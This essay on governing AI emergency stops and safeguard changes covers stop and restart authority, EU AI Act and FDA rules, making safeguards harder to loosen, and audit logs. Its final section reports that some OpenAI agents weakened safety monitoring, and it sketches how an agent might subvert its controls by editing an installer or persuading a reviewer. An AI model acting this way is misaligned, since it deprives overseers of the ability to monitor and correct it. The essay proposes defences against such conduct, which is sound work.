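An emergency stop can come too late if only one person is allowed to order it and that person is asleep. Toyota let any worker on its production line pull a cord to halt the line, and Amazon later let customer service agents withdraw a product after reports of defects. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that both practices could be adapted for AI. They also suggest automatic stops for events that happen too fast for people to respond, such as the theft of a model's weights.

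Letting many people stop the system also has drawbacks. Staff would learn to ignore alarms if many were false, and an immediate stop can alert an attacker whom the security team is still trying to identify.

Restarting a system should be harder than stopping it. Medical trials already work this way, as O'Brien and colleagues describe. A company or an independent safety board can pause a trial after one participant falls ill, but the board then investigates and regulators review its recommendation. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its Covid-19 trials. The recruiting employer could let any recruiter stop an agent and let the engineer on call stop all of them, but require both an engineer and a compliance officer to approve a restart.

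At OpenAI, the teams that respond to alarms can pause an activity, but senior managers decide the larger questions. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions.

In the framework, OpenAI also pledges to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) notes that the pledge is voluntary, although EU law requires frontier developers to have a policy of this kind. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These commitments are useful, but OpenAI still judges for itself whether it has met them.

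### Powers under the EU's AI Act

European law gives outsiders some power to order a stop. The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Four articles matter most here:

| Article | Who acts | Duty or power |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider of a high-risk system | Must let a person halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure |
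| 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it if there is reason to think it breaks the Act |
| 79 | National authority | Can order a provider or other operator to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system that breaks the Act |
| 93 | European Commission | Can request that the developer of a general-purpose model reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

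The duties in Articles 14 and 20 won't apply to recruitment systems until 2 December 2027. From then on, Article 26 will also require the employer to suspend the assistant if the employer has reason to think that using it as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Under Article 79, the authority gives the company no more than 15 working days to act. If the company doesn't act adequately, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the other member states. The Commission can enforce a request under Article 93 by fining a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

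Companies also have a right to be heard. The EU's general product-safety enforcement rules, which cover orders under Article 79, normally give a company at least 10 working days to respond before an authority acts. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the order promptly.

### Speed and due process in the United States

The United States has no comparable general power, so the government resorted to export controls in June 2026. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a full shutdown and consider whether using it could disrupt critical infrastructure, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Congress has not enacted the proposed "AI Kill Switch" bill.

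Anthropic has proposed a narrower power in a draft bill, which it had been circulating in Congress when Politico published it in October 2026. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The case for stopping a system before a hearing is strongest when the harm spreads quickly and is irreversible. If a model is helping people attack hospitals, the attackers can keep using it while a court takes three days to decide. A developer may also know far more about its model than the government does, so requiring full proof first would reward the company for withholding evidence.

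Officials can be wrong, and they can misuse an emergency power to punish a company they dislike. A hearing forces them to state the danger precisely, which also helps engineers choose a narrower restriction. According to Anthropic, the June order gave no such details, and customers who had done nothing wrong lost the service.

American food law offers a reasonable compromise. If a company refuses to recall dangerous food, the Food and Drug Administration can order it to stop distribution immediately, but must offer a hearing within two days. An AI law could copy this and make the order expire after, say, ten days unless a judge extends it. The judge would need access to classified evidence and an independent technical expert, since neither side's account would be enough. The law would also have to let the judge extend the order briefly if the evidence wasn't ready. Otherwise, a dangerous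 model could return to service because the court had run out of time.

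## Legal limits on change and the risk of weakened safeguards

An operator that stops a dangerous system still has to repair it, and in some fields the operator can't legally release the repaired version until somebody has reassessed it. Medical devices are already subject to this kind of rule. The EU's AI Act will apply a similar rule to recruitment systems from December 2027.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

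Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

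Planned changes are therefore exempt. Article 43(4) also says so explicitly for systems that continue to learn in use, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank whose members include companies and regulators, applies the test to a retailer's system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs:

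| Change | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also uses it to assess staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis | Probably, unless the assessment covered this |
| The retailer uses it for all advertised jobs | Unclear |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Unclear; accuracy may shift between groups |
| The retailer lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page | Unclear, even though no code changes |
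| The vendor swaps in a newer general-purpose model | Depends on what the assessment planned for |

A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Article 96 of the Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on substantial modification, but these were still in preparation when CERRE published its paper in June. Until they are published, the employer has to be careful even with ordinary settings.

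A new assessment may not take very long for a recruitment system, because the Act lets the provider do it without an outside body. CERRE notes that under general EU product guidance, a company does not have to repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. Assessment takes longer for most medical AI, which needs an outside assessor.

CERRE suggests that the guidelines cover changes to filters, safety thresholds and system prompts. These are the settings an operator is most likely to change in an emergency. Article 20 requires a provider to correct an unlawful system immediately, but the quickest correction could itself be a substantial modification. The provider can avoid this by describing its emergency restrictions in the initial assessment, or by disabling the feature until it has assessed the repair.

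The Act also gives some companies a reason not to improve their systems. It largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its duties take effect, but only until their design changes significantly. An employer could keep an old, biased ranking model because a better one would bring the whole system under the Act.

A rule that ignored small updates, by contrast, could let large losses of accuracy build up. Suppose a provider retrains its model every month, and its plan allows accuracy for any group of applicants to fall by up to 1 percentage point from the previous version. Accuracy for applicants with foreign degrees could then fall by 0.5 points every month, or 6 points over a year, without breaking the limit. CERRE proposes checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification. A simpler safeguard is to compare every update with the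 version that the provider originally assessed, which would block the third update in this example.

Even a well-planned update can cause problems in another vendor's system. In another of CERRE's examples, a vendor recalibrates software that scores the risk of surgery. A different vendor's alarm system uses those scores to decide how closely to watch each patient, so the alarm system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Plans should therefore include telling customers about the change if their systems depend on the output.

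### Change plans for medical AI in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed version of the same idea. Since a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with a new device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without another submission. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should have three parts:

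- A description of each planned change
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing the changes, including the results that each must achieve
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests control the risks

In the December 2024 version of this guidance, the FDA gives the example of intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original model detects 90% of cases and the plan allows that rate to fall by at most 2 percentage points.

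If the retrained model cuts false alarms from 20 a day to 12, and tests rule out a loss of more than 2 points in detection, the manufacturer can release it after updating the label and informing users. If retraining also enables the model to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new authorisation to advertise this, because the plan contained no tests of prediction.

A manufacturer can also lose the exemption by departing from its own protocol. In the FDA's example of ventilator software, the plan covered the change, but the manufacturer needed a new submission because it had to test the change against a different reference standard from the one it had promised. The FDA also asks manufacturers whether they have criteria for rolling back an update, which they should set before anything goes wrong.

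Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a lung disease from CT scans, shows that a plan can cover a fairly large change. Its first version used only the scans. The second adds another type of model that also considers age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The share of cases detected rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. That increase could be chance, but the test ruled out a loss of 10 points or more, which was the plan's requirement. The old model remains as a fallback for patients without a lung-capacity measurement.

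Fibresolve's maker employs some of the researchers who wrote the study. A 10-point margin is also generous when the first version detected only 41% of cases. Using the same patients makes the comparison fair, but if the company chose several more versions this way, it could end up with a model that works better on those 300 people than on anyone else.

Few manufacturers use these plans, although the counts disagree:

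| Count | Devices | With a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dabek and colleagues, 2023–2025 | 794 | 43 (5.4%) |
| Study of devices authorised in 2024 | 168 | 28 (16.7%) |
| Innolitics, 2025 | 295 | 30 (10%) |
| Innolitics, second quarter of 2026 | 86 | 12 (14%) |

The first row comes from Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, and the second from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. The others come from the consultancy Innolitics, in its *2025 Year in Review* and *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). The figures can't all measure the same thing, because the 58 plans in the second and third rows outnumber the 43 that Dabek's team found over three years. But even the highest count is only about one device in six.

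Dabek's team concluded that unidentified barriers remain. One likely barrier is that a manufacturer has to know in advance what it will want to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* raises this objection to an EU proposal for similar plans in its medical device law, since makers of innovative devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply.

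### Whether a plan could cover a new general-purpose model

A provider could probably plan a model swap under either system, but only a fairly specific one. The AI Act requires a "detailed description" of planned changes but doesn't specify how much detail is enough. The FDA wants a plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that an FDA plan does not permit "unrestricted model replacement".

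It seems plausible to plan on replacing one named model with its next version if that version passes 2,000 fixed test cases and loses no more than 1 point for any group, but not to plan on using whichever model is best at the time.

Rented models add another difficulty, because the developer of a general-purpose model can alter it and so change how a medical system behaves without the hospital doing anything (Khan and Saeed, 2026, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*).

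Even a fixed version becomes unavailable when its developer withdraws it, so an operator that keeps a warm standby should include the standby in the initial assessment. This adds the cost of a second set of tests, but without them the standby could be technically ready in an emergency and still be illegal to use.

### Safeguards that loosen as quickly as they tighten

The most serious objection to reconfigurability is that an operator who can tighten a safeguard in minutes can usually loosen it just as quickly. Somebody could weaken a safeguard under pressure, or for bad reasons, before anyone can object. Loosening isn't always bad, though. Anthropic's narrower biology classifier gave many people better answers at apparently little risk.

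A single employee can sometimes weaken safeguards. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and bypassed its review process.

Commercial pressure can have a similar effect. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook turned on emergency measures to slow the spread of false and inflammatory posts. It turned many off afterwards and brought some back on 6 January 2021, as rioters attacked the Capitol. Frances Haugen, a former employee, said the company had removed the measures "to prioritize growth over safety". Facebook disputed this and said it had kept some in place well after the election.

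AI developers may also loosen safeguards in response to competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly.

Governments can demand weaker safeguards too. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new users in the UK, after reports that the British government had secretly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. Apple was able to make this change in one country and keep the protection elsewhere. Vincent reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes" and that Anthropic refused. A developer that can change one setting for one customer could give in to such a demand quietly.

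A company with a rigid system can also give in to pressure, for example by switching to a model with fewer safeguards. But if the switch takes three weeks, employees, customers and journalists have time to notice it, and a court may have time to hear a challenge. Making systems quick to change removes this accidental protection, so operators need to replace it deliberately.

### Moving work to places with weaker rules

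Routing can weaken protection even if nobody intends it to. Suppose one country requires a human review that costs $3 per ranking and another doesn't. A router set to minimise cost will send rankings to the second country whenever the policy file allows it. Choosing a location for its weaker rules is called regulatory arbitrage.

Companies have done this with contracts and training. In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from terms with its Irish company to terms under US law, though it said it would offer everyone the same privacy controls. In 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia, where they could use advanced American chips that export controls kept out of China. Rerouting individual requests would be harder for outsiders to detect, because the contract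 and the answer could both stay the same.

Arbitrage by moving servers works only if the rule depends on the server's location. The AI Act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside it, so the Munich office would not avoid the Act by ranking its applicants on a server in Virginia. The employer's policy file should likewise apply rules according to where the applicant or job is, not the server. Where a rule does depend on the server's location, the router should choose only from a fixed list of countries, and adding a country to that list should need the same approval as removing a safeguard.

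### Making loosening harder than tightening

American drug law already treats the two directions differently. A manufacturer can add or strengthen a warning on a drug's label as soon as it notifies the FDA, but generally needs approval before weakening one. The recruiting employer could build a similar asymmetry into its control plane:

| Change | Who must approve it | Earliest start |
|---|---|---|
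| Add a restriction | One engineer on call | Immediately |
| Undo a new restriction that has broken the service, within an hour | The same engineer, who must report it | Immediately |
| Remove any other restriction | An engineer and a compliance officer | After 24 hours |
| Change these approval rules | A compliance officer and a board member | After seven days |

Without the rule in the last row, one engineer could edit the approval rules to drop the second signature and then remove the safeguard alone.

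The software also has to distinguish changes that tighten safeguards from changes that loosen them. This is feasible for written rules, because the solver used with Cedar can check that a new version allows nothing that the old one refused. No such proof exists for a classifier or a model. A new model might refuse more hacking requests but fewer requests about weapons, and a stricter self-harm filter might block somebody who is asking for help. If the employer can't tell whether a change loosens safeguards, it should assume that it does, and have a second approver on call so that this doesn't stop an urgent repair.

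Restrictions will also pile up if they are easier to add than to remove. If staff add five a month and reviewers clear four, the system will have 24 unnecessary restrictions after two years. Automatic expiry would solve this, but it would remove a necessary safeguard whenever somebody forgot to renew it. A better rule is to let temporary exceptions expire automatically but keep temporary restrictions until somebody reviews them. Overdue reviews would go to a senior manager.

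Two-person approval works well against mistakes and insiders acting alone, but less well against pressure from executives. Suppose each approver would wrongly accept a harmful change 10% of the time. If they judge independently, both accept only 1% of such changes. But if an executive pushes for half of the harmful changes, and both approvers always give in on those and judge the rest independently, they accept 50.5% overall.

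The second approver should therefore report to somebody other than the manager who wants the change. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers some support for this. It requires developers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) from DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital department. A product manager who owns a risk could propose a looser threshold, and someone from the monitoring side could approve or reject it. A chief executive willing to replace both of them could still force the change through.

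### Records and notices for outsiders

People outside the company can resist such pressure only if they learn about the change. A signed log helps by recording who made each change, who approved it and when. Each entry can also include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone with a copy of the latest fingerprint can detect later edits to the history.

Public logs have worked well for the certificates that prove a website's identity. In 2015, Google found in one that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. An AI developer can't publish everything, because the details of a classifier would help attackers, but it could publish a fingerprint of each change immediately and show the full entry to an auditor, who could confirm that the two match. Such a log would have given an auditor a chance to question Fable 5's hidden limits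 before launch.

Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will act in time. After the incident in May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July the public file contained an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was praising Hitler. Readers could connect the instruction to Grok's behavior, but only after the instruction was in use. xAI later blamed a wider set of faulty instructions.

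A log also records settings, which may not match what the system does. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Auditors of an AI service should likewise send test requests from ordinary accounts that the company can't identify as theirs.

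Advance notice gives customers time to object or leave. The employer might require its supplier to give 14 days' notice before loosening any safeguard, except when undoing a faulty restriction. It would need to put this requirement in the contract. It should also promise the supplier similar notice of its own changes, because CERRE finds that the AI Act does not directly require a customer that modifies a system to tell the original provider. Notice to a regulator is useful where customers benefit from the weaker safeguard, as an employer might if its supplier dropped a check for bias. But neither kind of notice would reveal a change that a government had ordered the company to keep secret.

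### Keeping AI agents away from their own controls

AI agents increasingly write and release software, which could include the software that restricts them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. Kaptein and colleagues argue that nobody can independently audit, update or enforce a safeguard that runs as part of the agent. Operators should therefore keep the gateway, policy files and logs under accounts that the agent cannot use or change.

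Separate accounts alone don't protect the controls, because an agent that can't edit a policy file may still be able to edit the program that installs it, or persuade a busy engineer to approve a harmless-looking change. If an agent proposes a change to the controls, software it can't alter should show the reviewer which past requests would get a different verdict, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary alone.

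An agent that monitors other agents needs some power over the controls, since it may notice an attack long before a person does. The employer could let it add restrictions and pause work, but never remove a restriction or restart anything. A faulty monitor could still halt the whole service, so the employer should limit how many agents it can pause before a person has to confirm.
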